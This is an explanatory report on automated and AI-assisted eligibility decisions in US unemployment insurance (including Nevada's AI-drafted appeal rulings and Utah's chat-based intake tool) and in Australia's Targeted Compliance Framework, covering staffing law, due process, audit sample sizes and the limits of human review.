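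Fraud findings almost never pass the handbook's test, because they require a judgement about what the claimant intended. A mismatch in the records may establish that someone was paid too much, but the cause could be a misunderstanding or an employer's error rather than fraud. The ban on automated fraud findings therefore fits the test well. The ban on automated overpayment findings is stricter than the test, since it takes no judgement to establish that a state overpaid when it accidentally paid the same week twice.

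### Do the two texts conflict?

Ho and colleagues argue that the letter and the handbook conflict. If only a merit-staffed employee may decide eligibility, a computer program may not deny the woman benefits for her week on holiday, but the handbook allows it to. Tools that analyse a case for an adjudicator might also be unlawful, because analysing facts is reserved for merit-staffed employees too. The department did not rescind any earlier guidance when it issued the letter.

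One could try to reconcile the texts by reading the reserved list as a choice between civil servants and contractors, since the letter is mainly about contractors. The letter also relies on a federal definition under which discretion belongs to government when "two or more alternative courses of action exist" and existing policy doesn't settle the choice. A program that decides only cases with one possible conclusion arguably exercises no discretion.

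This reading is unconvincing because the letter also addresses automated data processing. Contractors may handle such processing only if it has no effect on eligibility decisions. The department probably wouldn't have added that condition if it had meant to leave automated eligibility decisions alone. Ho and colleagues are therefore probably right that the texts conflict, at least for eligibility.

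Because of this uncertainty, a cautious state may refuse to automate even the holiday case and keep people waiting, while a bolder one may also automate the library case. During the pandemic, many states had to choose between missing federal payment deadlines and possibly breaking the staffing rule, and they experimented with AI.

### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues think that clarifying who may decide wouldn't be enough. Under the US Constitution, the government can't take away someone's benefit without due process (a fair procedure). In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that how much procedure is fair depends partly on the risk of an "erroneous deprivation" and on how far additional safeguards would reduce it. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency can't know this risk without measuring it, so adopting AI without evaluation is likely to violate due process.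 They want technology to assist civil servants and don't propose replacing them.

Their argument is strongest about human decisions. In the US food assistance programme, where only merit-staffed employees may certify applicants, 34% of denials were improper in 2019 and 45% in 2023. Some of these were procedural faults such as inadequate notice, so the share of people wrongly refused food aid must be smaller. Even so, a decision can't be assumed sound because a merit-staffed employee made it.

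Acting on fraud flags without evaluation can also harm claimants when no system issues a final decision, because stopping payment on a legitimate claim is itself an adverse decision. California's unemployment agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a vendor's tool had marked as possibly fraudulent, and about 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate.

Michigan could have discovered its problem by picking 20 unchecked fraud findings at random and investigating each properly. It could have expected to find 18 or 19 wrong, and the chance of finding fewer than 15 was about 0.2%. The check would have taken a few days of work and might have prevented about 20,000 false accusations.

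An evaluation has to count wrongful denials separately from wrongful payments. In a hypothetical comparison, adjudicators and a program each decide the same 1,000 claims. The adjudicators wrongly deny 30 people and wrongly pay 40, while the program wrongly denies 50 and wrongly pays 10. The program makes ten fewer mistakes but deprives 20 more people of money they are owed. It is therefore worse by the constitutional measure, although an agency concerned about overspending might report it as an improvement.

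An acceptable error rate also does little for a claimant whose case is decided wrongly. She still needs notice, a reason she can understand, and someone with the authority to reopen the case. Evaluation can establish whether these safeguards work, but an agency still has to provide them when its average results are good.

### What unions and advocates would answer

Supporters of merit staffing point to dangers that an accuracy test could miss. The Century Foundation's *Merit Staffing in State Employment Service and Unemployment Insurance Programs* defends it as a guarantee of impartiality and public scrutiny that keeps political cronies and profiteers from acting in the government's name. In one example of what they fear, an Ohio subcontractor took money to remove fraud flags from applications and advertised the service on Instagram. The system's flags might have been perfectly accurate,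 and testing them would not have revealed what she was doing.

Advocates also object that contractors serve jobseekers less well. Public Citizen, which represents a public employees' union in court, claims that studies have repeatedly found civil servants more effective. The National Employment Law Project's *On AFSCME’s Lawsuit Challenging USDOL Final Rule* objects in similar terms to letting states privatise job search and placement help. Both were discussing help with finding work, so their evidence doesn't show whether civil servants make better decisions on fraud than contractors or software.

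The more important reply is that an agency trying to save money may not test its system, or may not publish a bad result. An employee whom politicians can't easily dismiss is in a better position to report that the findings look wrong. This is a good reason to keep merit-staffed employees and have them evaluate the system, but it gives little reason to assume that a finding is correct because one of them signed it.

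### Federal guidance in 2025 and 2026

Recent federal changes have loosened the rules on whom states may hire but haven't settled which decisions software may make. In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management withdrew its 2024 position that states must use government employees in programmes with a merit-staffing requirement. Its *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025) allows a state to use contract staff unless another law or regulation prevents it, although the state must still certify that it has a merit system.

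It isn't clear how much this changes for unemployment insurance. The U.S. Department of Labor's 2021 letter is guidance, so a state could argue that it isn't the kind of legal obstacle the personnel office meant. The department could reply that the letter interprets the Social Security Act, which is that kind of obstacle. The department lists the letter as active, with no end date.

In August 2026 the department abolished the merit-staffing requirement for a different programme, the Employment Service, which matches jobseekers with vacancies. The change takes effect on 19 October 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Announcing the Publication of the Wagner-Peyser Act Employment Service Staffing Final Rule* (2026). The department had dropped the same requirement in 2020 and restored it in 2023 for all but three states. It now believes the Wagner-Peyser Act, the 1933 law that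 established the Employment Service, never gave it the power to impose the requirement.

AFSCME, the union Public Citizen represents, sued on 10 September, according to *DOL Rule Opens Job Services To Outsourcing, Union Says* (Brill, 2026). Public Citizen says the union argues that the department has misread the law and that the change is arbitrary.

The department couldn't easily extend its argument to benefit decisions, because the Social Security Act explicitly mentions merit standards for staff. But the same state office may both match people with jobs and pay their benefits. From 19 October, a contractor there could recommend vacancies to Irena but would have to call in a merit-staffed employee if she asked whether she would lose her benefits by turning one down.

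None of these changes deals with automated decisions. The titles of the department's latest letters on unemployment insurance, up to and including the U.S. Department of Labor's *UIPL 01-27*, mention neither AI nor merit staffing. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026) describes federal action on AI, but in training and career services rather than unemployment insurance. A state that wants a program to deny the woman benefits for her holiday week can still cite the 2012 handbook, although a claimant's lawyer can respond with the 2021 letter.

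## Nevada and Utah: AI assistance under payment deadlines and quality audits

US states also have to decide unemployment claims quickly. Under federal rules, a state should make at least 87% of first payments within 14 days of the end of the first week for which it owes benefit, or within 21 days if it has no unpaid waiting week. Either way, a claimant who qualifies should have her money about four weeks after she applies.

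An agency could meet this deadline by investigating less. The U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook 301* (2005) therefore requires investigations to be complete enough for the agency to be reasonably sure that its decision follows the law, but not so exhaustive that they unduly delay payment. Each state must also audit a random sample of its decisions.

Nevada and Utah have both turned to generative AI under these pressures. Nevada's tool drafts rulings on appeals, while Utah's gathers and organises the facts for the employee who makes the first decision.

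### The audit, and what happened in 2020

The main audit covers decisions that depend on a claimant's circumstances, such as why she left her job or whether she is available for work. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's 2012 revision of the handbook, a state samples at least 60 of these decisions every quarter, or 100 if it issued 100,000 or more in the previous year. Half of the sampled decisions concern how the job ended. Auditors score each decision out of 100 on the information obtained from the claimant, the employer and others, how the law was applied, and the written decision. A decision passes if it scores 95 or 100, and 75% of decisions must pass.

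Auditors work from the agency's records and don't contact the claimant. They can therefore fail a correct decision because the adjudicator didn't ask a necessary question, or pass a wrong one if the record looks complete.

Ho and colleagues report that some states received up to 33 times their normal number of claims in 2020. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. For much of the year, more than a third of applicants across the country waited over a month for benefits, so roughly two thirds of first payments at most can have met a deadline that 87% were supposed to meet.

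The evidence on quality is less direct, since it doesn't include audit scores. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes states paying the wrong amounts and paying ineligible people, and claimants filling in forms incorrectly or applying to the wrong programme. Ho and colleagues cite a federal estimate that 11% of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, about $100 billion, went to fraud. A new federal programme with unfamiliar rules caused some of the errors, but the evidence still makes it hard to believe that the delays led to more careful decisions. Speed and quality can fall together because mistakes create more work, including appeals.

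Nevada's claims, for example, rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, and by 2023 the state had more than 40,000 appeals waiting. AI could in principle improve both speed and quality in such a state by saving time, but it could also make both worse by introducing errors.

### What a sample of 60 or 100 can detect

If 75% of the decisions in a random sample of $n$ pass, the 95% margin of error is

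$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{n-1}}.$$

The calculated margin of error is 8.5 percentage points for a large state's 100 cases and 11.0 for a small state's 60, which matches the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefits Timeliness and Quality (BTQ) Review System* (2017). A large state that scores 75% in one quarter may have a true pass rate anywhere from about 66% to 84%. Combining four quarters narrows the margin to 4.2 points for a large state and 5.5 for a small one.

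An audit of this size would probably detect a large drop in quality but miss a moderate one. If a state's true pass rate fell from 75% to 50% after it introduced an AI tool, a comparison of the quarters before and after would have a 97% chance of finding a statistically significant drop with 100 cases per quarter, and an 83% chance with 60. If the rate fell to 65%, the chances would be only about one in three with 100 cases and less than one in four with 60, even though one in ten of all decisions would have gone from passing to failing.

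The audit is weaker still if staff use the tool for only some decisions. If they use it for a fifth of them, about 20 of the 100 sampled cases involve AI, and the margin of error for those 20 is about 19 points. The audit may also miss rare errors. If the tool cites the wrong law in 1% of cases, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 60 has a 55% chance.

Nevada's tool works on appeals, which have a separate, smaller audit. In states with fewer than 40,000 appeals a year, which included Nevada in 2015, auditors review 20 appeals a quarter. In 80% of them, the hearing and decision must earn at least 85% of the available points. With 20 cases the margin of error is 18 points, so a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 62% to 98%. Auditors can't score a case if the recording of the hearing is missing or inaudible, so they evidently use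 the recording as well as the written ruling, which is an advantage for finding AI errors.

### From a hearing to a signed ruling in Nevada

Gizmodo and Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describe the process:

1. A referee, the official who decides appeals, holds a hearing by video call. Software transcribes it.
2. The system takes in the transcript and the documents from both sides. It also searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals for relevant passages and gives them to the language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.
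3. The model recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, and drafts a ruling with reasons.
4. The referee checks the draft and the law it cites. If she agrees, she signs it. If she doesn't, she revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

Nevada investigates a draft only when a referee rejects it, which could discourage disagreement, as the typed justifications did in Poland. The state could correct this by also investigating a random share of accepted drafts.

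### When the tool came into use, and how accurate it is

Nevada approved a contract with Google in August 2024, and the project's total price is $2.6 million. Accounts conflict about when the tool came into use. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, describes a working system that had cut the time to a decision "by up to 75%". Route Fifty also described the tool as in use in May 2025. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals because it had been less accurate than the agency wanted, and planned to introduce it "in the coming weeks". By September 2026 the agency had begun using it, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies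 using AI* (2026).

The March 2026 report is more credible on this point because it explains the delay and quotes the agency's director, Christopher Sewell, who said that teaching the system to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The time savings claimed in 2025 therefore probably came from tests or estimates. The tool also can't account for most of the drop in the backlog. Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024, before the tool launched, that the backlog had already fallen from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000.

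The award entry gives no accuracy figures. It lists consistency and equity as "significantly improved" without a number, and cites benchmarks from the Department of Justice, presumably a mistake for the Department of Labor. The contract required a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers judged the system's decision correct. In tests, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law or didn't use all the documents. Sewell says the agency has fixed both problems.

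The reliability of the 90% success rate depends on how the workers judged the AI's drafts. If they compared each draft with the existing ruling on an old appeal, the test was close to a blind re-decision, because the referee had never seen the draft. If they instead read the draft and decided whether it seemed correct, automation bias could have raised the score. The reliability also depends on the number of tests, which Gizmodo put at dozens in 2024. If 45 of 50 decisions are correct, the true rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%.

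If the tool does get 90% of rulings right and referees catch half of its errors, 50 rulings in every 1,000 will be wrong. Referees working without AI may do better or worse than that. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of US unemployment benefit denials over the past ten years were improper, though most of those decisions would have come before the appeal stage.

Errors of fact are especially serious in an appeal. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If a referee signs a ruling that contains an invented fact, a court may be unable to overturn it.

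### Does careful checking use up the time saved?

Morgan Shah, also of Nevada Legal Services, argued in Gizmodo that the agency gets the time savings it wants "only if the review is very cursory". The agency's own estimates give her argument some support. In May 2025 its chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said the AI took two minutes to produce a decision and the referee took another three to five to check it. By March 2026 an agency spokesperson estimated that human review took 10 to 30 minutes.

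The time saved depends on how long the ruling would have taken to write. In 2024 the agency said the average was three hours, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, but Stanfield said that a very simple ruling could take 15 minutes and one with many witnesses and documents up to a day. A check of 10 to 30 minutes would save at most five minutes on the simple ruling and could add up to 15. The consultant Bryan Driscoll makes the same point about simple cases in an opinion piece for The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*.

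For longer rulings, Shah's objection is too strong. If a referee needs $w$ minutes to write a ruling herself and $r$ minutes to check a draft, and has to rewrite a share $q$ of drafts from scratch, the tool saves her time whenever

$$r < (1-q)w.$$

If the work takes her an average of 180 minutes without AI and she has to rewrite one draft in ten, using AI would save time as long as each check took less than 162 minutes. With one-hour checks, she would still save more than half her time.

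The agency's figure of 30 minutes is harder to defend for the longest cases. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, the transcript would be 45,000 words long, and a referee reading 250 words a minute would need three hours to read it. Reading all of it would still be worthwhile if the ruling would otherwise take a day, but the agency would have to allow three hours for it.

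Referees could therefore decide simple appeals without the tool, and long ones could get much more checking than the agency has announced. The risk is that managers will use the five-minute figure to set how many appeals each referee must decide. Driscoll thinks a referee who often rejects drafts would then know that they had become "the bottleneck".

### The referee was at the hearing

Stanfield responded to worries about a quick check by telling Route Fifty that referees "were there" and took part in the hearing, so they know what to look for in the draft.

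This reply is good but incomplete. A reviewer who knows only the file has to trust the summary of a witness's evidence. A referee who questioned the witness will probably notice if the draft reverses what he said. She can also judge whether he was believable, which is hard to do from a transcript.

Her memory helps less with the errors that the agency found in its tests. She can't tell from having heard the witnesses whether the draft cites the right law, and she may not notice that a document is missing if nobody discussed it at length. Stanfield also said the tool can find law that a referee "may never have seen before", which she then simply verifies. But reading the cited section only confirms that it exists and seems relevant. To know that no other section fits better, she has to do some of the research that the tool was meant to save her.

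Referees' memories of a hearing also fade. They have 30 days to issue a ruling, and a referee who hears several similar cases a week could easily confuse them by the time she reads the draft. The agency could ask her to write down her provisional decision and the two or three facts behind it at the end of the hearing, before she sees any draft. This would take a few minutes and would show how often she changed her mind after reading the draft, as it would for a caseworker who chooses a group before seeing the score.

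Stanfield told Gizmodo that a committee would check for bias and invented content weekly during development and quarterly after launch. State senator Dina Neal told Nevada Current in 2026 that nobody had reviewed cases where the system failed or staff showed automation bias. She wants an audit. Lawmakers will consider a bill on government use of AI in the session that begins in February 2027.

### Utah's tool stops before the decision

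Utah's adjudicators interview claimants and employers by phone and then decide whether the claimant is eligible, according to a job advertisement from the Utah Department of Workforce Services. The state's new tool takes over part of the interviewing. It uses Google's Gemini model to ask claimants questions in a chat and adapts them to the answers. It then gives the adjudicator a summary of the case, a timeline and relevant points of law. (Federal staffing guidance lets contractors record answers to a set list of questions, but a chat that chooses its own questions is a less clear case.)

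This description comes from the vendor, Novatio Solutions (2026), which announced a "successful deployment" in March 2026 after nine weeks of work. The announcement contains no figures on speed or accuracy. It quotes Patrick Frost of the Utah agency, who believed the project "has the potential" to reduce follow-up calls to claimants about how their jobs ended. His wording suggests that the agency hadn't yet measured a reduction. In *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Adjudicator Assistance (AIAA)*, Zeichner, Perez and colleagues (2024) presented a prototype based on the same basic idea, which the Department of Labor was developing with Stanford University and Colorado's agency to help adjudicators.

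Utah's approach seems safer than Nevada's because the adjudicator has to reach the conclusion herself. This would help in a hypothetical case where a warehouse worker quits after her employer moves her to night shifts, when she has no childcare. Under the law in this example, she gets benefits only if she raised the problem with her employer before leaving, which she did in an email.

In a system like Nevada's, the model overlooks the email, which is the fourth of six documents. The draft ruling wrongly says that the claimant left without raising the problem, then states the law correctly and reaches a denial that follows logically from both. Because the draft is internally consistent, the referee finds the error only if she remembers the email or opens the documents.

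In a system like Utah's, the timeline has an entry for the new shifts and another for the resignation, with nothing in between. The adjudicator has to decide whether the worker raised the problem. When she sees the gap, she can search the chat for the answer or phone the worker.

The advantage disappears if the summary includes the sentence "Claimant did not contact her employer." The adjudicator then has an answer to her question and, like the referee, no reason to look further. A summary can also steer her towards a conclusion without stating one, particularly if its legal points all favour the same side. Whatever the vendor calls it, whether a summary organises evidence or recommends a decision therefore depends on what it contains.

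### What each reviewer has to open

| Possible error | Referee checking a draft ruling | Adjudicator deciding from a summary |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is invented or distorted | The part of the transcript behind each important finding | The claimant's or employer's own words behind each entry that could decide the case |
| Evidence is missing | The full list of documents, and every document the draft doesn't mention | The whole chat and the employer's reply |
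| Nobody asked the right question | Her notes, and the parties if she has to reopen the hearing | No existing record will help, so she has to phone the claimant |
| The law is wrong | The cited section and any others that might apply | The law itself, preferably before she reads the tool's legal points |
| The conclusion is wrong | Her provisional decision from the end of the hearing | Her own reasoning, since the tool shouldn't have offered a conclusion |

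Software could speed up much of this work by linking each finding in a draft to the matching moment in the hearing and listing the documents the draft didn't use. The referee could then spend her time on the evidence instead of searching for it. Digital Government Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* likewise recommends transparent interfaces and adequate resources for people who oversee AI in public benefits. Links would help less with omissions, because a fact missing from the draft has no sentence to link from.

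The main weakness of Utah's design is that the chat may leave out a question that matters. In Nevada, a referee runs the hearing and can follow up an odd answer on the spot. In Utah, the chat runs the first interview, and if it doesn't include a question about whether the worker raised her problem, that fact may not be in any record available to the adjudicator. A follow-up call would reveal it, but the agency hopes to make fewer of those calls. The agency could keep calling a random sample of claimants whose chats look complete and count how often the call changes the decision.

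### Measuring the two tools

Nevada can calculate an override rate, although the number is ambiguous. Utah has no such rate because its adjudicators don't receive a recommended decision that they could change. If a misleading summary leads an adjudicator to a wrong denial, the log contains only an ordinary staff decision.

To measure how much the summaries influence decisions, Utah would need adjudicators to decide cases again blind, with the full chat and the employer's reply but no summary. The federal audit can help only a little because its sample is small. Utah was in the 100-case group in the Department of Labor's figures for 2015. Only half of those cases concern how a job ended, and the margin of error for that half is 12.1 points.

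Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment insurance at the Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should only use such tools once they have established that the tools are "as good as or better than a human". In Nevada this would mean comparing rulings that referees write alone with rulings they make from AI drafts, and having both sets judged by people who don't know which is which. The agency would need about 680 rulings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% correct to 85%. The federal audit covers 20 appeals a quarter, so it would take more than eight years to reach 680.

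Nevada could run the comparison much faster with the old appeals it already uses for testing. Referees who hadn't heard the original case could decide it from the recording and documents, half with a draft and half without. They would lack the memory of the hearing that Stanfield relies on, so the test might make the drafts look more dangerous than they are. A smaller trial with new appeals could then show how much being at the hearing matters.

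## Australia's payment penalties, with human checks set by a points system

In Australia, whether a public servant checks a decision to stop a jobseeker's payment depends mainly on how many duties the jobseeker has already missed, unlike in Nevada, where a referee checks every ruling that the AI drafts.

People on Australian income support must carry out tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs, which the government calls mutual obligations. Since July 2018, the government has enforced these obligations through a points system called the Targeted Compliance Framework. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a large and mostly automated computer system runs the framework. The computer system applies fixed rules and uses no machine learning. If an AI system reported missed obligations instead, the human reviewers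 would still have the same powers and see the same cases.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and is responsible for the whole framework. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on the heaviest penalties. Contracted employment providers deal with about 70% of the roughly 700,000 jobseekers in the main programme, and the rest report online.

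### Five demerits before a public servant looks

Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A jobseeker who misses a duty without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider holds a capability interview to check whether she can do what her job plan requires. After five in six months, Services Australia checks the same thing in a capability assessment. Some failures, such as missing a job interview arranged by the provider, take her straight to the next review. If she isn't capable, she returns to the Green Zone. If Services Australia finds her capable, she enters the Penalty Zone.

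There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs her one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

A suspension is a separate and much more common measure. It stops the payment until the jobseeker gives a valid reason or meets a reconnection requirement, a task that puts her back in touch with the provider. She then gets the payment in full.

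Suppose Irena lives in Australia and misses appointments because she is caring for her seriously ill mother. She once mentioned this to her provider, who didn't record it.

| Stage | Irena's payment | Who considers her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment in the Green or Warning Zone | Stops after five business days unless she gives a valid reason or reconnects | The provider, if she makes contact; otherwise nobody |
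| Third demerit | No further effect | The provider, at the capability interview |
| Fifth demerit | No further effect | A Services Australia officer, in about 30 minutes |
| Missed appointment in the Penalty Zone | Stops at once | Nobody until it has stopped, then the provider and a Services Australia officer |
| Third failure in the Penalty Zone | Cancelled | An officer considers her excuse, but until July 2024 nobody considered whether cancelling was appropriate |
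| No reconnection within four weeks of a suspension | Cancelled | Nobody, when the software cancels automatically |

Services Australia's computer also compares each reported failure with other dates on the jobseeker's record. It would reject a failure reported for a day when Irena had an official exemption, but it can't take account of a mother's illness that nobody recorded.

### What a points threshold can detect

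Public servants see very few of these cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 jobseekers in 2023–24, and that 6,895 of those people received a financial penalty. Services Australia carried out 3,820 capability assessments for providers' clients from July to September 2024. If suspensions continued at the 2023–24 rate, there were about 90 suspensions for every assessment.

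A sensible argument for a threshold is that someone who keeps missing appointments may have a lasting problem that her job plan doesn't address, and a points system can identify such people with little effort. It is much worse at finding occasional errors.

In an invented example, two jobseekers each have 13 fortnightly appointments in six months. Their provider accepts no reasons for a recorded failure and would find either jobseeker capable after a third demerit. The first has an untreated illness and misses 40% of her appointments, so she has about a 65% chance of reaching five demerits. The second attends every appointment, but the provider wrongly records a failure 10% of the time. The second jobseeker has about a 75% chance of getting at least one wrong demerit and a 0.6% chance of reaching five.

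The real results fit the first half of this example. In those three months, Services Australia found that 51% of the people it assessed weren't capable of meeting their requirements. The points system had flagged people who needed help, but by then most of them had collected five demerits and some had probably lost payments.

A software fault doesn't add to anyone's points in a way that would raise suspicion. In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff found an error, present since 2018, that kept jobseekers in the Penalty Zone for too long. They found a similar error in 2021. The two errors affected 1,165 people, and DEWR didn't fix them until August and September 2023. The repairs caused a third error, which led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 people. A fourth error had put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before their capability assessment was complete, so the software had bypassed the one check by a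 public servant that was supposed to come first.

DEWR could instead send a case to a person when something about the decision looks doubtful. It told the Ombudsman about an app that would flag providers who book appointments that clash with medical ones, who enter appointments retrospectively to apply a demerit, or whose demerits suddenly increase. DEWR first said it had built the app, then said the app was incomplete and would be gathering data by late 2025. These flags would help with providers' errors, but for software errors DEWR would also need to check a random sample of cases after every change to the system.

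### The contracted provider as reviewer

Until the fifth demerit, the reviewer is usually an employee of the provider. She has an advantage over a public servant because she meets the jobseeker regularly and agreed the job plan with him. If she accepts his reason, he gets no demerit, and she can also change the job plan or restore a suspended payment.

Her authority runs out in the Penalty Zone, where Services Australia decides whether there is a reasonable excuse. But Services Australia doesn't review the demerits that brought the jobseeker there. It sends anyone who disputes a demerit back to the provider or to DEWR, and nobody can appeal against the result of a capability assessment. Irena would have to take her complaint about five demerits to the organisation that gave them to her, or to a department that has never met her. (US guidance reserves decisions on eligibility for civil servants,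 whereas an Australian contractor can suspend a payment.)

The officer at Services Australia depends on what the provider wrote down. Investigators from the Commonwealth Ombudsman who observed interviews found the providers' records minimal and generic. In the examples they reviewed, the result depended most on whether jobseekers could speak up for themselves to an officer they had never dealt with. About 60% of the findings that someone wasn't capable were based on newly disclosed information. Some of that information may have been new only to Services Australia, as Irena's would have been.

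For the other 40%, roughly 780 people in three months, officers disagreed with the requirements for some other reason. Other checks also found many faults in providers' work.

| What was checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Services Australia: 18,170 failures in the Penalty Zone, April 2022 to July 2024 | Rejected 27% after talking to the jobseeker |
| DEWR: failures recorded against people heading for the Penalty Zone, July 2022 to July 2024 | Removed 19% |
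| DEWR: failures that put people into the Penalty Zone, same period | Removed 17% |
| DEWR: a review of providers' capability interviews, early 2024 | In 54%, the provider hadn't followed the procedure for updating the requirements of someone it had found not capable |

Medical conditions accounted for 21% of the rejected failures in the Penalty Zone, and confusion about the requirement for another 21%. In 7% there had been no failure. A provider who knew the jobseeker well might have discovered an illness. But people probably explain themselves more fully once their money has stopped, so the provider may never have heard the reason.

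None of these rates applies to ordinary suspensions, because each check covered people who were already in trouble. DEWR could estimate how often first demerits are wrong by phoning a random sample of people who have just received one. If about 20% were wrong, DEWR would need 400 completed calls to measure the rate to within four percentage points.

Providers have little reason to correct their own mistakes. They both help jobseekers and police them, and checking an excuse takes staff time. DEWR rates them on sustained employment, progress to employment, quality of service and licensing standards. The accuracy of demerits isn't a separate category, and a provider gets a "moderate" rating on any measure that lacks enough data. Penalties for providers were also rare. Between July 2022 and July 2024, DEWR issued 11 warning notices and one performance improvement plan. It began asking providers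 to explain inappropriate use of the framework only in May 2024, and asked 29 of them.

Complaints could have revealed more, but DEWR couldn't say how many succeeded or how many provider decisions jobseekers had challenged. Jobseekers made 11,652 complaints in those two years, 94% of them about providers. Per person served, providers received over six times as many complaints as the online service, although providers' clients have more contact with staff and often have greater difficulties.

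### A law that said "may" and software that didn't

Before April 2022, a Services Australia officer had to cancel a jobseeker's payment after a third failure in the Penalty Zone unless the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the officer now had to decide whether there was a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was an appropriate response. The government's explanatory notes give the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

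Neither the software nor the officers' procedures changed. The system cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and the officers didn't consider the second question either.

In each of these cancellations, a person investigated the jobseeker's excuse before the automatic last step, although news reports often call the cancellations automatic. If Irena could have phoned to say she wasn't coming, an officer might fairly have decided that she had no excuse. He might also have thought it wrong to take four weeks' income from a woman caring for her mother, but the process gave him no chance to say so.

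The usual figure of 964 is the correct number of people affected. DEWR's records show 985 such cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, so some people lost their payment more than once. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but an average of 16% of people in the providers' programme.

The count covers only one kind of cancellation. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the July 2024 pause, under a separate rule for people who fail to reconnect within four weeks. The Ombudsman also notes concerns about earlier cancellations under that rule. He cites, but hasn't ruled on, a figure of more than 300,000 illegal cancellations from an analysis reported by the Guardian.

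Asking the second question would often have changed the outcome. DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or 68%. Old cases are hard to judge from incomplete records, but DEWR's own review suggests that most of these people shouldn't have lost their payments.

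### Why the checks missed it

Before the change, DEWR told Services Australia that it didn't intend to alter any process. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important", but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again after DEWR repeated its assurance. Within DEWR, the policy team thought the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood the amendment.

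Both agencies had quality checks, but they carried them out on the assumption that the existing process was lawful. To detect the error, someone had to compare the law with the steps on the screen. More officers would not have helped. Having a second officer decide the case again without seeing the first decision would also have failed if both officers followed the same guidance.

External lawyers first warned DEWR about the cancellations in September 2023, while advising it on something else. DEWR received their draft advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July, almost ten months after the first warning. At the average rate, about 350 of the 985 cancellations would have happened in those months. A service needs someone with the authority to pause a penalty while lawyers work out whether it is legal, because an unlawful penalty can leave a person without money for food, whereas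 delaying a lawful one costs the government a few weeks of payments.

DEWR also hired the consultancy Deloitte to compare the computer system with policy and business rules. The review ran from December 2024 to June 2025. According to the Ombudsman's summary, Deloitte found that the system was increasingly unstable and that its logic didn't match the law or the policy. Deloitte couldn't give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

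Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR that October for not following appropriate review and oversight processes on its final report. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the page that publishes the report, records a further corrected version in February 2026. The report's main conclusion still seems sound, since the Ombudsman reached a similar one in his own investigation.

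### Human oversight of AI, but not of this system

DEWR's published account of human oversight sounds much stronger than the one in these investigations. In its AI transparency statement of February 2026, DEWR says it builds human checks into critical stages and that AI "is not used for automated decision making". AI may guide or recommend a decision, but a person makes it. An AI Adoption Committee oversees all the AI DEWR deploys and advises the responsible official on AI that providers use. DEWR also has a framework for assessing its contractors' AI.

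The same statement distinguishes AI from traditional rules-based systems. The Targeted Compliance Framework is rules-based, so it probably falls outside the committee's remit. If a provider used AI to suggest which absences deserved a demerit, that tool would fall within the remit, but the software that then stops the payment might not. The payment software matters more to jobseekers, because they lose money at that step.

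Parliament had tried to provide wider protection. The 2022 law that introduced the discretion also required DEWR's secretary, its top official, to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. The framework was to apply to technology in employment services generally, not only to AI. The secretary still hadn't issued the framework when the Ombudsman published his first report more than three years later.

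### The restart in October 2026

DEWR accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations. By March 2025 it had already paused further cancellations and the one-week and two-week penalties, but suspensions for missed appointments continued. In August 2025, ACOSS (2025), the national council of welfare organisations, said suspensions were affecting nearly 240,000 people every three months.

In December 2025 the government announced funding for human decision-makers. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that these decision-makers will consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before any payment is reduced or cancelled for missed obligations. DEWR also promises to remove automated decisions "where required by law".

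The first round of compensation had already shown that a review achieves little if it waits for people to come forward. DEWR found enough in its own files to recommend compensation for 603 people and asked the other 361 for more information. Only 54 replied, and 37 of those then qualified. The rest might not have qualified at the same rate, but some probably had a good case and had moved, lost their papers or given up on the department.

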